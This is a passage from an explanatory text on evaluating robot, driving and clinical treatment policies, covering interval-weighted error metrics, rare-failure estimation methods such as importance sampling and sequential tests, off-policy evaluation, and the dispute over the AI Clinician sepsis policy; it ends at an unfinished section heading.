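Huang and colleagues then align the predicted actions with the expert's in two ways. Temporal ensembling averages a policy's predictions when several cover the same moment, as the robot's software does during a real run. Dynamic time warping lets a predicted action match the expert's action one step earlier or later, so a slightly late grasp isn't treated as a wrong movement. The final score is the median error over the marked moments.

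They tested 27 policies in simulation, with 20 attempts at each of 12 tasks. CI-MSE reached a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for plain error. The table breaks this down by what varied between the policies, with regret in percentage points of success. (One policy belongs to two groups.)

| What varied | Policies | ρ, plain error | ρ, CI-MSE | Regret, plain error | Regret, CI-MSE |
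|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 25.8 | 0 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Size of the action network | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Vision-language backbone | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All policies | 27 | −0.61 | −0.87 | 42.5 | 0 |

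Plain error ranked the policies almost exactly backwards when they differed in the amount of training data. The policy trained on only 20% of the data had the lowest plain error and the lowest success rate, 10.8%. The others succeeded in 17.5% to 20.0% of attempts. CI-MSE correctly put the 20% policy last. It scored the other four within 1% of each other, and 240 attempts were too few to distinguish their success rates, so the order among those four means little.

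Dividing each error by the size of the movement didn't fix the reversal, and the correlation stayed at +0.90. The marked moments must therefore matter for some reason other than their small movements.

The zeros in the CI-MSE column are partly luck. Among the action networks of different sizes, the best policy's CI-MSE was 2.891 and the runner-up's was 2.893 (in thousandths), though their success rates were 28.7% and 22.5%. The overall regret also depends heavily on one policy, π0.5, which succeeded in 53.3% of attempts, while no other policy exceeded 29%. Without π0.5, CI-MSE's advantage over plain error is smaller but still large. Selecting by CI-MSE then gives a policy 1.2 points below the best, and selecting by plain error gives one 17.9 points below.

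Huang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.30 for the improvement in rank correlation. The interval accounts for chance variation in the attempts but not for the choice of policies, so a different set of 27 could give a result outside it. They also checked their alignment settings on the same 27 policies and reported the best ones they tried. This probably makes CI-MSE look slightly better than it is, although it beat plain error across a wide range of settings.

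### Intervals and alignment

CI-MSE changes which moments count and how it compares actions, so either change could explain the improvement. Huang and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Regret is in brackets.

| | No alignment | Both kinds of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| All moments | −0.61 (42.5) | −0.69 (35.4) |
| Marked intervals only | −0.78 (25.8) | −0.87 (0) |

Restricting the score to the marked intervals improves the rank correlation by 0.17 or 0.18, and alignment improves it by 0.08 or 0.09, so the intervals account for about two-thirds of the gain. Selecting the best policy required both. With the intervals alone, the regret was 25.8 points, and adding either kind of alignment reduced it to zero.

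The intervals don't have to be exact. Moving them by up to 40% of their length, or lengthening or shortening them by less than a second, barely changed the correlation.

### New conditions and real robots

CI-MSE was less reliable when both the recordings and the attempts differed from the training data. With objects in new positions, its rank correlation was −0.88, compared with −0.77 for plain error, and both metrics ranked the best policy first. With new backgrounds and table textures, the correlations were about equal (−0.66 and −0.68), but CI-MSE had a regret of 1.4 points and plain error 12.5. On unfamiliar tasks, CI-MSE had the better correlation (−0.69 compared with −0.36), but both metrics had a regret of 12 points. Many policies almost never succeeded on the unfamiliar tasks or with the new backgrounds, which made them hard to rank by any method.

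The team also tested policies on a real robot arm that poured water, moved a computer mouse onto its pad, folded a towel and unplugged a charger. For each task they compared four policies in new environments and again with new objects, which gave eight comparisons. CI-MSE ranked the policies better than plain error in five, equally well in two and worse in one. It lowered the regret in two and left it unchanged in the other six. Each comparison is weak evidence on its own because it ranks only four policies.

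Most of the poor results came from the towel and charger tasks. Different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations for these tasks, so a policy could get a high error just for moving like the person it learned from. With the charger in new environments, the worst of the four policies scored best on both metrics. It was 358 Elo points behind the best policy, which would be expected to win about 89% of comparisons between single attempts, counting ties as half.

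Huang and colleagues acknowledge that CI-MSE can't measure the consequences of an action, so it may penalise a valid method that no demonstrator used. They recommend it for short manipulation tasks but not for long ones that depend on planning or memory, and they don't propose it as a replacement for trials on the robot.

Two further problems arise when failures are rare. The simulated policies failed in 47% to 97% of attempts, so the results don't show whether CI-MSE can distinguish a policy that fails once in a hundred attempts from one that fails once in a thousand. A median is also insensitive to rare errors, so a policy that lunges the wrong way in 2% of the marked moments will have almost the same median error as one that never does.

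### What the weights miss

Giving steps outside the critical ones a weight of zero is right only if mistakes there don't reduce return. If each of policy B's ten ordinary mistakes per episode reduced return by 0.005, B would lose 0.05 in total and A only 0.02, but a score limited to critical steps would still rank B above A.

Developers could make this worse by training for the marked moments. When Ciftci and colleagues gave extra weight to states near the object, their policies almost always failed. A metric that covered only those states might not have revealed the damage, since a policy can grasp a bottle perfectly and then drop it on the way to the table. None of the differences between Huang and colleagues' 27 policies involved extra training on the marked moments, so their results don't show how well CI-MSE would work once developers started optimising for it.

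Weights also can't make up for missing data. With critical steps in 2% of episodes, 1,000 recorded episodes contain about 20 of them. A policy that errs on 5% of critical steps has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting all 20 right, however heavily the evaluator weights them. Bastani and colleagues found a similar problem in a simplified version of Pong. Their 31-node tree played perfectly in trials, but they then used a logic solver to find a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball. Adding one node removed the fault, and they used the solver to prove that no others remained.

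Even when the recordings include the right moment, they may show it from a different state than the one the policy reaches. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 offline metrics with the results of about 1,700 trials in which a robot hand tried to pick up a network connector and plug it in. None of the metrics tracked how often the hand picked up the connector. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at first contact, which recorded observations don't reproduce. Marking the moment of contact wouldn't solve this, because the recording shows where the demonstrator's hand touched the connector, and the policy's hand may arrive at a different angle. Five metrics tracked successful insertion, but only among 21 policies of one type, and all five measured how smooth and direct the predicted movement was.

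CI-MSE would also miss the most common failure on Cowling's robot, an arm that never leaves its resting position. The marked intervals begin when the recorded arm has already moved to within a few centimetres of an object, so a policy that would never start moving can still get an excellent score. Giving the idle opening more weight would make the problem worse, because it would reward keeping still.

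Cowling recommends reporting how often the arm starts separately from how often it succeeds once started. Error in the marked intervals could help predict only the second figure.

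## Estimating return when failures are rare

An evaluator can avoid relying on agreement metrics by running the policy and averaging its returns. This works well for a robot arm that fails half the time, because a few dozen trials give a rough failure rate. But a policy that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure.

### How many episodes it takes

If 2% of episodes contain a critical state, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that 50 held-out episodes contain none. A run of successes still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. A policy with failure rate f completes n episodes without failing with probability (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. After n successes in a row, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Fifty successes only rule out rates above about 6%. To rule out rates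 above 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs 30,000 episodes without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails.

Comparing two policies takes more episodes still. For failure rates f₁ and f₂, the usual formula for the number of episodes per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂) ] / (f₁ − f₂)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Telling a failure rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 episodes per policy. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 per policy, even though one rate is still double the other.

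Severe failures also make the average return very noisy. If one episode in 10,000 loses 1,000 units of return, the average loss is 0.1 per episode, but the per-episode standard deviation is about 1,000 × √0.0001 = 10. Measuring the average loss with a standard error of 0.01, a tenth of its size, takes about (10/0.01)² = 1,000,000 episodes.

### Test driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this arithmetic for driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the company would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet,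 to have an 80% chance of showing any improvement. The same comparison would take 65 million miles for reported crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

Fleets have grown since then. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the 2013 national rate, that distance would involve about three deaths, so even a record with none would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's lowest threshold. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its own comparison and reports 95% fewer such crashes than for human drivers in the same areas, which works out to about 3 instead of 58. A gap that large is easy to detect, whereas Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles was for detecting a 20% improvement.

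The company's benchmark relies on adjustments for where its cars drive, but an outside analysis also found a lower crash rate. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles and puts the rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below that of human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. The company couldn't have used this data to decide whether to put driverless cars on the road, because all the miles were driven after it had done so.

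Kalra and Paddock's calculation also leaves out everything known about a car before it starts driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without other grounds for confidence, and that test miles should add to those grounds. If a car has either a tenth of the human death rate or twice the human rate, 100 million miles without a death reduce the probability of the higher rate to about 1% if engineers initially put it at 10%, but to 11% if they put it at 50%. The result therefore depends heavily on how well the engineers can justify their initial estimate, and the post concedes that strong safety claims remain hard to prove.

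### Testing dangerous situations more often

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws episodes from a test distribution q, under which failures are common, instead of the natural distribution p. The evaluator then weights each episode by p/q to correct for the difference. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed episodes divided by the number of episodes drawn.

Suppose an emergency arises on one trip in 1,000, and a policy crashes in 10% of emergencies and never otherwise. Its crash rate is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator simulates 1,000 trips and puts an emergency in half of them, so each emergency gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 trips end in a crash, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The evaluator would need about 526,000 ordinary trips to reach the same precision.

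The calculation assumes that the simulated car crashes as often in an emergency as a real one would, and that the evaluator knows how common emergencies are. If emergencies are twice as common as the evaluator thinks, the estimated crash rate is half the true rate.

Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure that the evaluator didn't expect. Suppose the policy also crashes in an unusual situation that arises on one trip in 5,000, but the test distribution includes it only once in 100,000 tests. The true crash rate is then 3 in 10,000. With 1,000 tests, there is a 99% chance that the situation never comes up, and the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000, a third of the true rate. If it does come up, that one crash has a weight of 20 and pushes the estimate above 2%. The estimates are correct only when averaged over many repetitions of the 1,000 tests.

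A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the natural distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound its weights. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) also uses a mixture, for a walking robot that fails about once in 2,800 episodes. Unexpected failures are still hard to find, because they remain rare in the tests drawn from the natural distribution.

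### Copying the runs that come close

Importance splitting keeps the natural probabilities but starts extra runs from states close to failure. Suppose a crash requires the gap to another car to fall below ten metres, then below two, then to zero. The evaluator simulates 1,000 trips, and 50 reach the first level. The evaluator then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states of those 50, and 50 of the new runs reach the second level. Another 1,000 runs from the second level produce 40 crashes. The estimated crash rate is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.04, or 1 in 10,000, after 3,000 runs.

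Importance splitting requires a simulator that can restart from any saved state, with enough randomness afterwards for the copies to turn out differently. It also needs a score for how close a run is to failure. The method's efficiency depends strongly on which levels of this score the evaluator chooses for copying runs, according to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026). *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) adds that the levels often need careful design. When a policy brakes late, the gap shrinks before the failure, so the evaluator can copy runs as they get closer to it. But when a policy occasionally misreads a red light as green, there may be no intermediate level to copy from.

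### Learning where a policy fails

When failures have no such score, past failures can show where to look, but a good policy has very few of them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) therefore used earlier versions of the policy, which had failed much more often during training. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from an episode's starting conditions, such as the shape of a track or the initial pose of a simulated human body.

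To find a single failure, the guided search draws many starting conditions, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails. In the median case, the policy for a simulated body fell about once in 110,000 random episodes, while the guided search found a fall in about 33. It reduced the number of episodes needed roughly 3,100-fold, compared with 198-fold for a simulated racing car. Training the policy for the body had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes. An evaluator who ran 300,000 random tests would still have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

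Estimating the failure rate is harder, because the tests have to cover every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling with

q(x) ∝ p(x) × √f(x),

where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure from starting condition x. If the predictions are exact, this choice minimises the variance. The square root means that a start with 100 times the predicted risk gets only ten times the extra testing. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the method needed 15,000 episodes for the body instead of 510,000, and 750 for the car instead of 11,000. These gains, 34-fold and 14-fold, are far smaller than those for finding one failure.

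The team also used the method to rank 50 versions of the body's policy, taken from different points in training, and pick the most reliable. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never fallen, so the evaluator could only guess among those. The guided estimates led to a policy more than three times as reliable.

Uesato and colleagues' main assumption is that weaker versions of the policy fail in ways related to how the final version fails. The predictor can be wrong about how often the policy fails overall, because the weights correct for that, but it must be roughly right about which starting conditions are riskier. If training removed all the old failures and introduced a new one, the predictor might direct tests to the wrong starting conditions. As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if several failures turn up,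 which at most doubles the number of tests.

### Making the traffic more dangerous

Starting conditions matter less on a long drive, where danger usually comes from what other drivers do. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a network to control the surrounding traffic. Most simulated cars drive as people do in recordings. At selected moments, the network raises the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. If a cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises it to 1 in 10, the weight of an episode where the cut-in happens is multiplied by 0.001.

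Training such a network is also a rare-event problem, because most moments in traffic contain no danger to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the non-critical states, which made up more than 99% of all steps, from the training data and joined the critical ones together.

Researchers tested a real car on two tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. After 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, the estimated crash rate was precise to within about 30%. With ordinary simulated traffic, that precision would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track.

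The results agree with those from ordinary simulated traffic, which Feng and colleagues assume represents real driving. If their model of human driving has too few cut-ins, both methods will give the same wrong crash rate. The tests also varied only road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, so they don't measure failures in snow.

A language model can fail without any change in its environment, because it samples its words at random. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust a copy of the model, rather than its environment, to make a chosen rare output more likely. They sample from the copy and weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ in their simplest setting, this was on average over 800 times as efficient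 as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to adjust the copy. With the small model GPT-2, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

This estimate is imprecise, but ordinary sampling would almost always return zero. The method needs access to the network's internal parameters and a smooth signal that guides the copy towards the event. The copy may also learn only one way of producing the event and rarely produce the others, which usually makes the estimate too low. Long outputs make this worse, because the weight is a product over every word.

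### Stopping a comparison early

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two policies is better can sometimes stop before the planned number of trials. But checking an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) designed a test called STEP that spreads a fixed allowance for false alarms over all the trials, so the evaluator can check after each one and stop once the success counts differ by enough. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

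Its successor, N-SCORE, accepts partial credit, so a robot that completes most of a task scores higher than one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running total X that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

X ← X × [ 1 + ξ(r_new − r_old) ],

where the two scores lie between 0 and 1, and the evaluator sets ξ, also between 0 and 1, from earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, and the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20. With ξ at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. N-SCORE reduced the number of trials by up to 70% compared with fixed-size tests, and partial credit by up to 50% compared with sequential tests that count only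 success and failure.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of policies. Ten policies make 45 pairs, so dividing a 5% error allowance equally leaves 0.11% for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) passes a settled pair's allowance on to the undecided pairs and chooses each trial to help settle them. It needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than other rigorous methods. It can also use simulator results to divide the allowance at the start. A poor simulator then wastes trials but doesn't raise the chance of a false ranking above the chosen limit, because the ranking uses only real trials.

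These tests assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions that matter. A change in lighting can undermine this, as Cowling's dim room shows. Stopping early also saves little when failures are rare. With failure rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, both policies succeed in about 9,997 of every 10,000 pairs, and these pairs leave X unchanged if only success counts. Even if STEP's best saving of 32% applied here, each policy would still need about 160,000 episodes instead of 235,000.

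### Extrapolating from the tail

The methods so far need at least some failures. A sample with none may still contain near misses, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these to predict what will happen at a much larger scale. For each of several hundred test questions, they measure the probability p that a language model gives a harmful answer. They convert it to a score,

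ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores to predict how the highest score grows with the logarithm of the number of questions.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 questions, the riskiest 1% have a p of at least 0.06% and the single riskiest has a p of 1.1%. Their scores are −2.0 and −1.5, so a tenfold increase in questions adds 0.5 to the score. Extending the line to 100,000 questions gives the riskiest one a score of −0.5, so it would get a harmful answer about 19% of the time.

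When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

The method assumes that the later questions come from the same source as the test questions and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Extreme-value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line far enough into the tail, but the sample may be too small to reach that far. A similar forecast for driving might extrapolate from how close each trip came to a collision. It would miss crashes with a separate cause, such as a sensor that fails in fog, if fog caused none of the near misses.

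### Agreement as a filter

If the expert's records include outcomes, an evaluator can estimate a policy's return without running it at all. *Reinforcement Learning* calls this off-policy evaluation. It is importance sampling again, with the expert's episodes as the tests. The weight of an episode is

W = [ π(a_1 | s_1) / π_E(a_1 | s_1) ] × … × [ π(a_H | s_H) / π_E(a_H | s_H) ],

and the estimated return is the average of W times each episode's total reward. The probabilities of how the world responds to each action are the same for both policies and cancel out, so the evaluator needs no simulator.

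For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, W is zero unless the expert took that action at every step. Only the outcomes of episodes with complete agreement therefore determine the estimate.

Suppose the logs cover 1,000 trips on which a driver met stopped traffic, half on dry roads and half in snow. Drivers braked early on 10% of the dry trips and 50% of the snowy ones, and late on the others. Every dry trip ended safely. In snow, 90% of the trips with early braking ended safely, compared with 60% of those with late braking. We can compare a policy that always brakes late with one that always brakes early.

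| Policy | Match rate | Safe trips among the matches | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always late | 70% | 86% | 80% |
| Always early | 30% | 92% | 95% |

The policy that crashes more has the higher match rate. The outcomes of the matching trips rank the policies correctly, but the raw percentages are off because snowy trips are over-represented among the early brakers and under-represented among the late ones. The weights correct this. For the early policy, 50 safe dry trips count ten times each and 225 safe snowy trips count twice each, which gives (500 + 450)/1,000 = 95%, the policy's true success rate.

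Low agreement counts against a policy when agreement is the score, but when agreement is used to filter episodes, low agreement leaves fewer to learn from, which makes the estimate less precise but not lower. The filter is unbiased if the expert sometimes takes the policy's action in every state the policy can reach, and if the logs record everything that influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome. If these logs didn't record the snow, the estimates would again be 86% and 92%.

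The filter discards a lot of data when episodes are long. If the expert takes the policy's action with probability 0.9 at each step, about 12% of 20-step episodes remain (0.9^20), and about 27 in a million 100-step episodes do. An episode that matches at 19 of 20 steps has a match rate of 95% but a weight of zero, because everything after the mismatch followed from an action that the policy wouldn't have taken.

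### When the logs contain few failures

Rare matches make rare failures even harder to measure. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of episodes, and an evaluator has 1,000 logged episodes of 20 steps. About 122 pass the matching filter, each with a weight of 8.2. The chance that none of them contains a failure is 29%, and each failure that appears adds 0.8 percentage points to the estimated rate. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 would take about 1.9 million logged episodes, compared with 235,000 trials of the policy itself.

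Those figures assume that failures survive the filter as often as successes do, but failures survive much less often when the expert is careful at critical steps. Policy A from the earlier two-policy example fails at a critical step in 2% of episodes. If the expert makes the same mistake once in 1,000 such steps, only one logged episode in 50,000 shows A's failure, and that episode has a weight of about 1,000. A log of 10,000 episodes has an 82% chance of containing none, which gives an estimated failure rate of zero. If it contains one, the estimate is 10%, although the true rate is 2%. If the expert never makes the mistake, as in the original example, no amount of logged data will reveal A's failures. Off-policy estimates of sepsis treatment also depend on how often clinicians took the policy's actions.

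More elaborate weights help only sometimes. One variant weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that step, since later actions can't have affected it. This does nothing for a failure that shows up only at the end, and it can make the variance worse. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) gives a two-step example in which the variance doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. Another variant divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes, which introduces some bias but usually reduces the variance. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that with either variant, the number of episodes needed can still grow as 2^H.

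*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows how much information the filter can discard. Its example has one state and two actions, and the logged policy picks between them at random. Over 20 steps, a policy that always picks the first action matches about one logged episode in a million. An evaluator who knows there is only one state can instead average the reward after each action and get an accurate estimate from a modest log. This method needs less data because it relies on knowledge of how the task works, and if that knowledge is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

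Knowing which states are critical can help in the same way. If an action affects neither the rewards nor the later states, the evaluator can leave it out of the weight without introducing bias. If only two of the 20 steps are critical, the filter would keep 0.9², or 81%, of the episodes instead of 12%. But if the expert never takes a fatal action, there would still be no examples of it to keep.

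## Comparing treatment policies with clinicians' decisions

Doctors can't let an untested policy treat patients in intensive care, so researchers usually evaluate treatment policies on hospital records. The records show what clinicians did and how patients fared, but not how those patients would have fared on the policy's doses.

The best-known example is the treatment of sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection, and blood pressure can fall dangerously. Doctors traditionally aim to keep mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg by giving intravenous fluids first, then adding a vasopressor (a drug that narrows blood vessels) if fluids aren't enough. The right balance between the two is still disputed, as *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains.

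### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed a policy from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. They then used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to assign each step to one of 750 states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not.

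The team counted how often each action led from one state to another, then calculated which policy would have the highest return if those frequencies held. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, with survival to hospital discharge as the outcome. The policy recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while patients received them 17% of the time.

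Komorowski and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence for the policy. One was an off-policy estimate of value, which was 56.9 for clinicians' treatment and 84.5 for the policy. A value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, in a group where 16.4% actually died.

The other was a plot of mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended, averaged over the patient's record. Mortality was lowest where the gap was close to zero and higher where patients had received much more or much less than recommended. The paper called for prospective trials, but Imperial College London's press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, already described the system's decisions as more reliable than those of human doctors.

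### Agreement, association and benefit

These results bear on three separate claims:

- The policy agrees with clinicians.
- Patients did better where clinicians happened to agree with the policy.
- Patients would do better if the policy chose their treatment.

Only the claim about what would happen under the policy is a reason to adopt it, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

The policy agreed with clinicians fairly often on vasopressors (58% of the time) and less often on fluids (36%). But patients received vasopressors only 17% of the time and the policy recommended them only 30% of the time, so at least 53% of the time clinicians gave none and the policy recommended none. These periods account for nearly all the agreement on vasopressors. When either the clinicians or the policy chose the drug, their doses matched at most about 11% of the time.

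The plot supports the claim that patients did better where clinicians agreed with the policy, but severity of illness can produce that pattern even when the policy is harmful. Suppose a policy recommends a low dose for all 1,000 patients in a group, 800 with mild illness and 200 with severe illness. Clinicians give the low dose to 90% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, and a high dose to the rest. The dose makes no difference in mild cases, but in severe cases 50% of patients die on the low dose and 40% on the high one.

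| Illness | Deaths where clinicians gave the recommended dose | Deaths where they gave more |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 36 of 720 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Severe | 20 of 40 (50%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |
| All | 56 of 760 (7%) | 68 of 240 (28%) |

Giving every patient the dose the policy recommends would raise deaths from 124 to 140, even though the 76% of patients whose clinicians agreed with the policy died about a quarter as often as the others. Those patients did better because most of them were less ill to begin with. Comparing patients of equal severity shows that the policy would cause more deaths, but only if the records measure severity as well as the doctors at the bedside could judge it.

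Recent studies still use agreement as a score. *medR* (2026) measures how often a policy matches clinicians' actions among patients who survived, because high agreement with those actions suggests safe and effective behaviour. But the harmful policy in the example above matches the treatment of 80% of survivors. Leaving out the patients who died also removes many of the cases in which a wrong dose mattered most.

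*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* compares the overall mix of doses a policy chose with the mix physicians chose across 15,835 operations. This is weaker evidence than a match rate, because a policy could use the right mix of doses but give them to the wrong patients. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses regression to test whether patients did worse when their treatment departed from the policy's recommendations. The regression adjusts only for recorded differences between patients.

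A better argument for staying close to clinicians' decisions is that the records contain more evidence about the treatments they commonly use. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) has a language model propose doses that clinicians might plausibly give, then uses estimated long-term value to choose among them. Staying close to clinicians' decisions makes such a policy easier to evaluate but doesn't show that it is better.

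### The same curve for useless policies

The problem with plotting mortality against dose gaps was known before the AI Clinician was published. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from the same Boston database and found a similar U-shaped curve. They also found U-shaped curves for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, all three curves looked the same. Komorowski and two of his AI Clinician co-authors also co-wrote this paper.

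For the policy of never treating, the gap is the dose the patient received, so the curve reflects the fact that sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The learned policy's curve looked similar because of how the team had grouped the doses. Most of the policy's dose levels were tiny compared with the largest doses in the records, so subtracting the recommended dose usually made little difference to the gap.

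The AI Clinician grouped doses in the same way, but the objection applies to it less well. Its second-highest vasopressor level covered 0.22 to 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is not negligible on a plot that extends to 1. Gottesman and colleagues therefore showed that a useless policy can produce this kind of curve, but did not show that the AI Clinician was useless. Komorowski and colleagues could have tested this by plotting the same curve for random doses and for no treatment, two policies they included only in their value estimates.

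In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a patient who received 800 ml more fluid than the policy recommended may have been sicker from the start.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They conceded a different flaw in the plot, which would count a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little as a perfect match. Their new plots added up the sizes of the gaps between given and recommended doses so that they couldn't cancel out. But these plots still didn't adjust for severity, and total gaps tend to be larger for patients who receive large doses, usually the sickest.

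Jeter and colleagues also noticed that the results differed between the two databases. In Boston, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended, while in the other hospitals it hardly changed. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the Boston test set was small (3,417 patients) and that earlier trials had left it unclear whether giving less fluid was harmful. Both points are reasonable, but they weaken the original paper's claim that mortality rose when patients received less of either treatment than the policy advised.

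### Few patients match throughout

The off-policy estimate depends mostly on patients whose whole treatment matched the policy. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, an average of only 25 matched the learned policy at every step. Those patients' records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

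Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep more of the data by treating their policy as if it took its recommended action 99% of the time and shared the other 1% among the remaining 24 actions. This stops a mismatch from reducing a patient's weight to zero. But each mismatch still makes the weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, so patients with several mismatches hardly affect the estimate.

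The patients whose treatment matches the policy's may also be unusually healthy. With one estimator, Gottesman and colleagues found that never treating anyone appeared best, because only patients who had needed neither drug nor fluid counted towards that policy's score. Jeter and colleagues noted the same pattern in the AI Clinician paper, where giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' treatment in most of the 500 models.

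Komorowski and colleagues accepted this explanation for the no-drug policy but said it couldn't apply to theirs, which recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. That answers the charge that their policy scored well by withholding treatment, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the policy were typical in other ways.

Jeter and colleagues also argued that a policy can avoid being penalized for deaths in hard cases by differing from the clinicians' decisions, because the estimate then gives those deaths almost no weight. The developers replied that the method also discards cases in which the clinicians chose badly. This is true, but discarding both kinds of case leaves little evidence about the decisions on which the policy and the clinicians disagree, which are the only ones where the policy could improve on the clinicians.

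Researchers can check off-policy estimates directly by letting the policy treat simulated patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment that did this after hiding each patient's glucose level and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. The off-policy estimates were optimistic, but the policy performed poorly in the simulator. The simulator was very simple, so the experiment shows that such an error can happen but not how large it would be in a hospital.

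Policies learned from the same records can also disagree with each other. Gottesman and colleagues retrained their policy four times, changing only the random starting point of the method that grouped patients into 100 states. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

### When to start vasopressin

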